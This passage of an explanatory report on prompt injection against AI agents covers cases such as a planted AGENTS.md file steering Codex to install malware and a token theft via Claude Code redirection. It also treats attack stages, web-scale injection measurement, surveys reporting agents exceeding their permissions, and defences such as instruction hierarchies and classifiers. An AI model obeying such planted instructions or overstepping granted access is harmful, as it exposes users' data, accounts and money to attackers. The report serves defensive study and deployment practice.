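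A case from October 2026 comes closer to hijacking. Coding agents look in a project folder for a text file of standing instructions from developers, often called AGENTS.md. The company Forever Security found such a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Disguised as engineering guidelines, it was written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious npm package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever's software stopped the attempt.

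The attack combined two behaviors that are safe separately. A website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without asking the user, and operating systems don't require approval for text files as they do for downloaded programs. Codex follows the instruction file in any folder it trusts, which includes Downloads once the user has worked there. A file planted this way could make the agent install software and change its own settings for the whole computer, so that every later session would run the attacker's command.

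Forever's researchers reproduced the attack, mostly with a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and Codex ran it in more than 90% of attempts. They also wrote a file that tried to redirect traffic from Anthropic's Claude Code to a server they controlled. This worked about half the time and gave them the user's login token, which they used to take over the account. Help Net Security's more detailed account places the token theft in this experiment, whereas TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes it to the file on the customer's machine. The success rates come from Forever, which sells the product that blocked the file.

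Nobody knows who wrote the planted file or how it reached the computer. The npm library has removed the package, but the same route is still open. According to TechRadar, the researchers believe the vendors have nothing to patch, since the agents are meant to follow instruction files. They advise keeping agents out of the Downloads folder and leaving approval steps and isolation switched on.

Another attempt targeted automated advertising review. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security group Unit 42, describes injections on live websites, including a scam page with hidden instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve the page as an advertisement. The attacker wanted a wrong decision and did not need the reviewer's tools or data.

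### The count of 21 attacks

The claim that 21 multi-stage attacks have already occurred comes from *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, January 2026). The paper divides an attack into seven stages. An attacker gets instructions into the model's input, overcomes the model's refusals, explores what the system can reach, makes the instructions persist, sends new orders, spreads to other systems and does the intended damage. Brodt and colleagues list 36 studies and incidents and mark the stages each one covered.

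The paper's abstract reports at least 21 attacks that covered four or more stages. The introduction gives at least 15, but only for 2025 and the start of 2026. The totals in the summary table add up to 22, probably because the table lists three five-stage attacks for 2024 while the text mentions two. The paper's list also has 21 entries from 2025 and 2026, but this is a different count, since six of them covered fewer than four stages.

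In their abstract, Brodt and colleagues refer to attacks on "production" systems, meaning products that people could use at the time. Most of the entries are researchers' demonstrations on such products, and some are laboratory studies. They count EchoLeak as a four-stage attack, although nobody is known to have been harmed by it. One of the four stages is persistence, which they credit to attacks whose text stays in a mailbox or document store for later retrieval, so an attack sent by ordinary email gains this stage if the email isn't deleted.

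The clearest financial loss on the list, an attack that covered three stages, is not among the 21. In November 2024, someone talked an agent called Freysa into releasing $47,000 in cryptocurrency, which Brodt and colleagues call the first real financial impact of such an attack. But Freysa was a public game whose organisers had challenged players to win the money this way, so it was not really a theft. The count of 21 is good evidence of serious flaws in commercial products, but not a measure of how many crimes have occurred.

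### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement of planted instructions in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many matches came from articles and tutorials about injections, so they checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Injections found through two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

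Most of these injections were not attempts at theft. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the archive on their own sites, and visitors had posted 1.8% in comments and similar places. About 4,000 of the full set were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, so a human visitor would not normally see them.

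Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised pages. Models followed the injections in up to 8% of trials when the page arrived as plain text, and smaller models followed them most often. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Together, these figures imply that an agent reading random pages would follow one of these injections less than once in a million pages, even at the 8% rate.

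That estimate is reassuring only about crude attacks placed at random. An attacker can put a page where a particular agent is likely to look, and a search for stock phrases will miss a page that doesn't use them. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's filter because it contained no such obvious wording. The archive also excludes private emails and documents, which are an office agent's most important inputs.

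The Google researchers who found the bird line also searched Common Crawl. Besides pranks, they found advertising and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages were meant to steal data, and some contained commands to delete a user's files, though Google considered the deletion example it showed unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages behind that increase, so it is hard to tell whether it came from many new attackers or a few active ones.

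Some traps are meant to make agents send money. Help Net Security reports that researchers at Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction and another that steered agents towards a donation link. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites that Zscaler found in July 2026, with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These pages prove that someone set a trap, but it would take a payment record to show that an agent sent money.

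Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint suspected organised tools because the same templates appeared on several domains, but the larger study weakens that inference. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including pranks and protective notices, so people evidently copy these texts from one another without belonging to any organisation.

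### Tools for sale

Criminals are nevertheless building products for this purpose. Underhill's August 2026 article *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* drew attention to them, but its evidence comes from *Notes from Underground*, a July report by the security company Proofpoint. The report describes tools on closed criminal forums that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month. Sellers also plan to put injections into online advertisements, which would then appear on otherwise respectable sites.

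Calendar invitations may be the most awkward of these for a deployer. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar before it is accepted, and an agent asked to summarise the day's meetings would read it. But Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDF files, given where the tool had placed it, and calls the techniques "still experimental".

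Proofpoint has seen little actual exploitation of agents and suggests this is because deceiving people still works well. A criminal who profits from phishing doesn't need to learn how a company's agent behaves. That could change as more companies connect agents to valuable systems, or if a $150 subscription lets criminals attack agents without learning how they behave.

Forum discussions offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of agents, indirect injection and the Model Context Protocol rose by 67%. Criminals also use these terms when discussing their own use of agents, and Help Net Security notes one seller whose hacking agent runs on stolen access keys. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safety rules, was still the most popular AI topic and grew faster, by roughly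 three quarters.

### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

None of these reports names a hospital, bank or industrial plant in which an outsider hijacked an agent and caused harm. Organisations have no general duty to report such an event, so they can often repair the damage quietly if they discover one. Attribution is also poor. Forever had the planted file and still could not say where it came from. Much of the public information comes from security companies, which have a commercial reason to publish alarming discoveries, while victims have good reasons to stay silent.

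The scarcity probably does not mean that agents are hard to hijack. Attacks succeeded against every model in the Gray Swan competition, and EchoLeak got past several safeguards in one of the world's most widely used office products. A better reason to think agents are safe for now is that the injections researchers find on the web are mostly crude, models usually ignore them, and criminals have easier targets. This gives some protection, but deployers do not control it, and it can disappear without any change to their agents.

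Limited deployment probably explains part of the gap in high-stakes settings. A 2026 Menlo survey, quoted by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, but only 23% to health apps and 20% to financial accounts. Those shares are still large enough to attract thieves, so low exposure can't be the whole explanation for consumers. For banks and hospitals, a count of incidents means little until someone establishes how many agents can act on payments or treatment without a person in between.

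Poor detection would hide some kinds of harm much better than others. A company will eventually notice that a payment went to the wrong account, even if it never learns that an injected instruction was the cause. If agents were already misdirecting payments on a large scale, unexplained losses should be accumulating. The theft of a document can go unnoticed because the original stays where it was. EchoLeak would have left the victim with a broken image, and ShadowLeak's traffic never passed through the victim's computer. The absence of reports is therefore modest evidence that large-scale payment fraud through agents is rare, but almost no evidence about data theft.

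The October file also shows how much detection can depend on luck. Forever's software blocked it because it pointed to a package already known to be malicious, and the researchers asked where the order had come from only after that. The package's campaign had gone unnoticed for about two years. The software might not have recognised an otherwise identical file that pointed to a new package.

The first four cases in the table below are demonstrations, and the last two are the work of attackers.

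| Case | Untrusted input | Access that made it harmful | Safeguard that failed or was missing | Found by | Known damage | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email | Worker's email and files; images in answers | Injection filter, link removal and list of approved sites | Aim Security | None | Microsoft fixed its servers |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Email | Gmail and web browsing | Separation of private data from outgoing requests | Researchers | None | OpenAI fixed the service |
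| GitHub tool server, 2025 | Public issue | Public and private projects | Rule against moving private data to public places | Invariant Labs | None outside the test | Deployers must narrow access |
| Manus | Email | Gmail and running code | Warning came after the action | Salt Labs | None outside the test | Vendor closed the gap |
| Fake email package | Tool code | Outgoing email | Check on the tool's origin | Security researchers | Copied messages, extent unclear | Remove the package |
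| Planted instruction file, 2026 | Text file in Downloads | Installing software and changing settings | Approval for downloaded instruction files | Forever Security | None known; attempt blocked | npm removed the package; the route remains open |

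## What do organisations do when they deploy an agent?

An organisation that deploys an agent decides what the agent can read, what it can change and which actions need a person's approval. These decisions largely determine what an attacker gains by hijacking the agent. No single document sets out the whole procedure, but developers and security specialists recommend mostly the same steps, which a careful deployer would take in roughly the order below. The last column largely follows *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. "Developer" means whoever builds the model or the agent.

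| Step | What it involves | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | Record every agent and name a person who answers for it | Deployer |
| Risk rating | Judge the worst that someone could do with the agent's access | Deployer |
| Choice of model and tools | Compare test results and check who wrote each tool | Deployer chooses; developer and tool provider supply the evidence |
| Permissions | Grant only the access that the task needs | Deployer; users for their own accounts |
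| Pre-launch testing | Attack the agent before it handles real work | Developer for the model; deployer for the finished agent |
| Limited pilot | Start with few users and close supervision | Deployer |
| Approval rules | Decide which actions must wait for a person | Deployer sets them; users approve |
| Logging | Record inputs, tool calls and approvals | Provider of the runtime builds it; deployer keeps the records |
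| Incident plan | Prepare to stop the agent, withdraw its credentials and repair the damage | Deployer, with help from developer and tool provider |
| Review after changes | Repeat the tests when the model, instructions or tools change | Deployer; developer and tool provider announce changes |

If the office worker's employer wants to introduce the mail-sorting agent, it starts with the inventory of agents, because nobody can restrict or switch off an agent they don't know about. The Russian security company Informzashchita, whose findings appear in CNews' *86% организаций не готовы автоматически остановить скомпрометированного ИИ-агента*, recommends that every agent have an owner, a stated purpose, a limited set of data sources and a list of actions it may take without confirmation. For the mail agent, that list might include filing a newsletter but not sending an invoice to a new address.

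The risk rating determines how thorough the later steps need to be. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang of the password management company 1Password recommends continuous attack testing for agents that can reach sensitive data or production systems. She considers standard controls and occasional checks enough for other agents. The mail agent reads confidential messages and writes to strangers, so it belongs in the stricter group even if its tasks are routine.

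The employer can't leave the testing to the model's developer, who has never seen the employer's mailbox, tools or settings. Repeated attacks by Nguyen and colleagues showed that the runtime also affects the outcome, so a model's test results can make a finished agent look safer or less safe than it is.

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a staged introduction for an assistant that helps security analysts search their records. The assistant first runs alongside normal work in a shadow pilot, then moves to limited production. The proposed measures for limited production include the completeness of audit records, the number of policy violations blocked, speed and cost. The plan is for future studies and has no results yet. A pilot is also weak evidence about attacks, because it may end before any outsider has tried one.

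Reviews after changes matter because an agent can change even if its deployer does nothing, for example when the developer updates the model. Wang wants a prepared set of attacks to run automatically whenever there is a new model, instruction or setting, so that human experts only need to investigate the differences.

### The Frontier Model Forum's four layers

The Forum published its brief on 3 June 2026 after discussions with security experts inside and outside its member companies. It calls the brief a preliminary overview and groups its advice by the part of the agent that each control protects.

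At the model layer, developers train the model to prioritise security and to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take precedence when they conflict. The system layer adds two kinds of control around the model. Deterministic controls are limits that ordinary software enforces, such as which files the agent can open and which network addresses it can contact. Filters are meant to detect malicious content but can miss some of it.

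The third layer is the harness, the Forum's word for what earlier sections called the runtime. Every action passes through it, so it is a natural place to record, check and block them. At the tool layer, some developers maintain directories of vetted tools but let users add others. The Forum suggests that deployers first try these other tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no real data.

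Because research on prompt injection is still maturing, the Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends deterministic limits on tools and actions as well. This makes deployers responsible for much of the work, since they control isolation, permissions, monitoring and logs. Developers remain responsible for making models more resistant to injection and memory poisoning. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it, although the Forum acknowledges that some can judge the risk better than others.

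The brief mostly describes what organisations can do and sets few firm limits. Its most specific proposal, from Meta, is that an agent should never combine all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but the Forum says only that this "may be beneficial" in higher-risk uses. For an email agent, it suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, restricting access to the inbox, or sending only to approved recipients. Each restriction would block a route for attackers, but an agent that ignores unknown senders also can't answer a new customer, and the Forum leaves that choice to the deployer.

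Several of the problems that it lists as open affect steps in the table directly:

- Deployers could grant permissions for one task and withdraw them immediately afterwards, but this suits a one-off job better than an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day.
- Existing login systems assume a predictable program acting for a single identified user or machine, which does not describe an agent that delegates work to other agents.
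- Many agent security problems have no standard benchmark or method of attack testing, so a deployer has no agreed pass mark before launch.
- Monitoring has to cover long chains of actions without exposing users' private data.
- People may click through approval requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight.

### Controls or only a process?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of the top ten security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first, according to a summary by the security company Aikido, is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker alters what the agent is trying to do. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists memory poisoning, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in them.

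OWASP recommends specific protections against manipulated input. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* mentions strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight, and Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* adds structural separation of untrusted content. OWASP also introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task needs. This goes further than least privilege, because a mail agent may need access to the send function without needing to choose the recipients itself.

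Input validation is the hardest of these to apply to an email agent, since legitimate and injected requests can look alike.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. The AIUC-1 Consortium argues in a briefing that the standard provides governance structures, such as risk committees and documentation, but no specific controls for agents. The controls it finds missing include checking the details of tool calls, logging injections and testing whether a compromised group of agents can be contained. Help Net Security summarises the briefing in the same article as Wang's advice. The consortium promotes a competing standard, so it has an interest in finding this gap. Still, a management standard generally lets each organisation choose its own response to the risks it identifies. A company could therefore document a sound process and still deploy an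 agent with no effective protection against a malicious email.

The Forum and OWASP name controls against manipulated input, while ISO/IEC 42001 mainly requires a process that may or may not lead to those controls. It is unknown whether the more specific advice prevents more incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, whose Stanford laboratory contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that no large long-term study has compared the two approaches. Koyejo co-founded the company Virtue AI, so he has an interest in the technical approach.

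### Two figures about readiness

According to Cisco's announcement of its *State of AI Security 2026* report, 83% of surveyed organisations had planned to deploy agents, while 29% "felt they were truly ready to leverage these technologies securely". The 29% figure is a self-assessment and doesn't show which controls those organisations had. Press coverage of the report, including an article by Help Net Security, makes the stronger claim that only 29% of organisations are prepared to secure their agents.

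The announcement does not describe the sample. The probable source is the Cisco AI Readiness Index 2025, since Pipeline reports the same 83% from it. According to Cisco, the index surveyed 8,000 senior IT and business leaders responsible for AI strategy at organisations with more than 500 employees. The sample is large, but many of these people may not know the details of their company's security. Cisco also benefits if customers feel unprepared, because it sells protection for agents. In March, Cisco (2026) announced new products for controlling agents' access.

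According to the AIUC-1 briefing, 21% of executives have complete visibility of agents' permissions, tool use and data access. Help Net Security does not name the survey behind this figure. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) attributes nearly identical wording to a survey by Akto, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents. But in Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), 21% is the share of organisations with a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of agents and their tool connections. An organisation could have such an inventory without knowing much about what its agents do with their access.

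Akto also says that 79% lack a governance policy for agent permissions and monitoring. This is exactly the remainder, so all three claims may be based on the same answers. The survey was also small. Akto describes the respondents as "100+" security leaders and architects, which Digital Commerce 360 reported as "hundreds".

### What other surveys add

Most other surveys also come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Token Security financed one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and helped write the questions. Saviynt and Okta, which published *Global CISO Insights 2026*, both sell software for managing identities and access. The sample sizes for the Saviynt and Okta surveys come from Çıtak (2026) and Kiteworks' *AI Agent Governance Gap Confirmed by Three 2026 Surveys*.

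| Survey | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Akto, 2025 | More than 100 security leaders and architects | 60% had made no formal assessment of agent or AI security risks in 12 months |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had unknown agents in their systems |
| Saviynt, 2026 | 235 senior security leaders at large companies | 92% lacked full visibility of AI identities; 95% doubted they could detect or contain misuse |
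| Okta, 2026 | 306 security executives | Fewer than half were confident they could identify every agent |

A company that has overlooked one agent out of fifty has to answer no when asked about "full" visibility or "every" agent, so the results don't show that most agents run without anybody's knowledge. The strict wording is still reasonable for security, because an attacker may need only one forgotten agent with a mailbox and working credentials.

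Informzashchita asked more directly about stopping a manipulated agent. It reports that 14% of companies can detect manipulation and block the action automatically, while another 14% can detect it but need human help to stop the agent. Another 25% rely on people to check high-risk results, 34% know about the risk but have no means of detecting or containing it, and 14% have not considered it. These numbers deserve little weight because Informzashchita sells security services and CNews gives neither the survey's sample nor its method. However, the survey measures detection and stopping separately, while most of the others combine them.

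The access that agents already have makes this gap more serious. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, found that agents could write to email systems at 40% of organisations, to code repositories at 25%, and to identity providers, which control who can log in to other systems, at 8%. It also reports that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted, and that 23% enforce their AI security rules at the moment of action. Another 31% rely mainly on employees complying with written policies, which do not constrain outsiders who email an agent.

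In a survey that the security company Zenity commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47% said they had experienced a security incident involving an agent within a year. These figures are consistent with the scarcity of confirmed hijackings, because an agent can open the wrong file without an attacker's involvement. They suggest that many deployers had granted more access than they meant to, or had failed to enforce the limits they set.

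### An independent study of working agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) portrays deployers as more cautious, and many organisations evidently do restrict their agents. The paper draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on human evaluation.

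However, they do so mainly to get reliable results. In the interviews, teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they expected to follow from design choices such as making an agent read-only. But 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. A read-only agent can't delete files or make payments, but it may still leak what it reads. EchoLeak, for example, worked without a tool for sending email. Ten steps are also enough to cause harm, since an email agent could read a malicious message, find a contract and send it to an attacker in three.

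This study and the vendors' surveys probably differ for more than one reason. Pan and colleagues questioned people who build and run particular agents and know their limits. A security chief has to answer for every agent in the company, including any that employees installed without asking.

### What developers disclose

A deployer who wants to choose a safe agent depends on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents, using public information available by 31 December 2025. The researchers, most of them at universities, recorded 45 items for each agent, including eight on safety, evaluation and social impact. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments.

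There was no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items (eight for each of 30 agents). Information was missing for 66% of items for agents aimed at businesses, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards for the agent itself. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because tools, memory and permissions also determine how an agent behaves.

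The Index measures disclosure, so an empty entry does not prove that a developer skipped a test. Companies may keep results private to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing themselves. Either way, a deployer has no results to take into account. The Index also predates this year's system cards, including the one for GPT-6 Astra.

Disclosure about basic controls was also incomplete. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of defences against prompt injection for seven agents and of isolation for nine. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that could run autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) did not. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. A company that depends on those agents might hesitate to do this if it only suspected a problem.

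Platforms for building agents often leave safeguards to the customer. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically after an event can run without approval. HubSpot reported a security test by an outside company but didn't publish the method or results. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on such a platform as a joint product. The platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model, so neither can judge the whole.

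### Why deployers skip steps

The surveys most often found gaps at the beginning and end of the sequence. Many organisations lack a complete inventory or a recent risk assessment, and few say they can stop a manipulated agent automatically. In between, the usual problem with permissions is that agents have more access than they need. There is less evidence on how many organisations test their agents by attacking them before launch, or retest them after a change.

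Speed is the usual explanation. Cisco suggests that organisations in a hurry may have bypassed their normal security vetting. According to Digital Commerce 360's account of the Akto survey, development and product teams drive adoption while security teams try to catch up. Managers can see the time an agent saves within days, but a risk assessment has no visible benefit unless something goes wrong.

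Informzashchita describes how agents end up with excess permissions. A business department starts a pilot to process email or customer requests faster, and grants broad access because the agent produces better results with more information. The security team gets involved after the pilot, when the agent already has access to a mailbox, file store or customer database. Restricting that access then makes a working product worse, and users will notice the lost convenience sooner than the reduced risk. Informzashchita recommends that the deployer set permissions before the pilot, so that the results show how useful the agent is with the access it will keep.

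Knowledge of what agents can access is also uneven within organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* describes a 2025 survey in which 71% of respondents considered the IT team informed about which data agents could access, compared with 47% for compliance staff, 39% for lawyers and 34% for executives. Those who would bear the legal and financial consequences thus often don't know what an agent can access, even when the people who set it up do.

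## Can model training and filters keep malicious instructions out?

Developers try to prevent hijacking in four main ways. They train the model to rank instructions by source, train it on simulated attacks, mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and run classifiers that look for injections. Each method has lowered attack success rates in tests, but none stops every attack. Deployers therefore need to know how much protection a low success rate gives, and against what kind of attacker.

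### Ranking instructions by source

In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the system message from the model's provider ranks highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's request and the output of tools, which includes any email or web page the agent retrieves. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact rule for conflicts between these sources. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

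Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Each role can further restrict the model's response within the limits set by the roles above it, but the model should ignore instructions that contradict those of a higher role. For example, if the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should follow the developer's instruction.

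The rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction may not conflict with any other. If the office worker asks the agent to sort her mail and a stranger's email asks it to forward an invoice, the agent can do both, as GPT-5 often did in INFUSE, and the rule read literally permits this. The method depends on a higher-ranking instruction already ruling out what the attacker wants, which is hard to arrange for an agent that must answer some of the requests in its email.

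To train a model to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a password secret. An attacking model writes a conflicting message from a lower-ranking role, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it within a fixed budget. The trained model earns a reward if its response still satisfies the higher-ranking instruction. Some tasks only look forbidden, so a model that learns to refuse everything scores badly.

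After this training, GPT-5-Mini handled 94.1% of cases correctly on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so almost 12% of cases still failed. The model also reached the top score on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injections against agents, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks.

The side effects were small. Science and mathematics scores stayed about the same. On two tests of needless refusal, the model improved greatly on one and dropped a point on the other. In ordinary chat, its answers beat those of the older model o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a separate user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

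Other models follow such rankings less reliably. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. It also cites evidence that a message can override the ranking by claiming authority, such as expertise. A company that rents a closed model can do little about this because the training requires access to the model's internals, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out.

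### Training on simulated attacks

In adversarial training, a developer runs an automated attacker against the agent in a simulated environment and keeps every injection that works. The developer then trains the model to ignore those injections and finish the user's task. This method relies on the training attacks resembling the ones the agent will meet later.

Training a model on even fairly simple injections can help. Nguyen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to prefer responses that follow the user over responses that follow an injection. Across 400 combinations of attack and job, the attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one.

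The main danger of training is that the agent learns to give up whenever its data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 of them before training. It completed 15 after a common form of training that teaches the model to repeat the actions it took when no attack was present.

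### When more attacks produced a weaker agent

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in the same study, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. The study compared two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%.

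The researchers then trained agents on each collection and tested them against one fixed attack and two adaptive ones, none of which appeared in the training. The adaptive attackers had about 250 tries at each of 40 new tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column shows the results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack generator.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
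|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

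PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four comparisons, but two of these differ by only one or two tasks. For Llama, PISmith's collection was just 7% larger, so the Llama results are little evidence about the effect of size. The headline result depends mostly on the difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, which would fall just short of conventional statistical significance if the two sets of 40 were independent samples.

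"Easier to hijack" is also relative to an agent trained on the smaller collection. According to Zorz, the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the worst of the trained agents resisted attacks on more than half of the tasks.

He and colleagues suspect that near-duplicate attacks explain much of the result. Rewarding a generator for each success does little to push it toward a second trick once it has found one that works. Both generators include a variety check, but these checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it passed its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

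To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and used a statistical method to reduce the descriptions to a short list of recurring techniques. A second model rated how fully the listed techniques explained a set of unseen attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, near 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or declined. PIPETTE uses the same rating during the search to give its generator an extra reward of

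s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the rating. A successful copy of a known technique earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's own scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

PIPETTE also gathered the most attacks and produced the most resistant agents in all four comparisons, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The explanation is unproven, because the generators differed in other ways and nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement. He and colleagues do not claim duplicates are the only cause. But a vendor's statement that it trained an agent on thousands of successful attacks means little unless the vendor also says how many different techniques those attacks used. The number of techniques also matters when judging GPT-6 Astra's training against GPT-Red.

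The complete PIPETTE method also changes the defensive training. The agent learns to check whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Because the developer knows where the injection is during training, the method can reward individual words that fit the user's task and penalise those that fit the attacker's. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60.

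### Marking untrusted text

The runtime can identify which text came from a tool and mark that text for the model by putting labels around it or altering its appearance. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. A deployer can add marking without retraining any model. Marking depends on the model treating marked text only as information, and on attackers being unable to imitate the marks convincingly.

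Spotlighting gave Qwen3-4B little protection in tests by He and colleagues. Across five fixed attacks, with 420 cases each, it reduced the attacks' average success rate only from 33.3% to 29.1%. It made almost no difference against an attack that imitates the formatting of a conversation, which succeeded in 45.7% of cases with spotlighting and 46.2% without it. The agent also completed four fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks with spotlighting.

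Repeating the user's request after each piece of retrieved text worked better in the same tests. It cut the average rate to 17.1%, and the model completed one fewer ordinary task. The repetition keeps the real task close to the point where the model chooses its next action, but it doesn't mark which text to distrust.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate model that learns from examples to distinguish injections from harmless text. It can inspect the text going into the agent's model, the actions coming out, or the activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In each case, it can catch only attacks that leave a pattern it recognises. The Frontier Model Forum lists all three options but gives no success rates. Only whoever runs the model can access its activations, so most customers of closed models can't inspect them.

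The simplest filters look for known phrases. David C warns against relying on these because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained classifiers can recognise more than fixed phrases, but their performance depends heavily on the attack. In He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, the input classifier PIGuard did best, reducing the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.3%. Meta's PromptGuard reduced it to 10.3%, stopping two of the five attacks completely but letting another succeed in 31% of cases.

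When these classifiers flag an email or page, they discard all of it, including whatever the user needed. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in 44.5% of cases without a defence, 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with PromptGuard. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from processing a message could therefore just trigger the filter.

False alarms are a separate problem. On the 97 ordinary tasks, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with either classifier than without one. Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 tasks without a classifier, 34 with PIGuard and 31 with PromptGuard. A deployer therefore can't infer a classifier's effect on one model's ordinary tasks from results for another model.

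MELON checks the agent's actions instead. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs, since these probably came from the retrieved text. The attack success rate on Qwen3-4B fell to 3.9%, but the agent completed seven fewer ordinary tasks and took 2 to 3.5 times as long. This kind of check can also block legitimate actions that depend on what an email says.

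### Five defences against the same attacks

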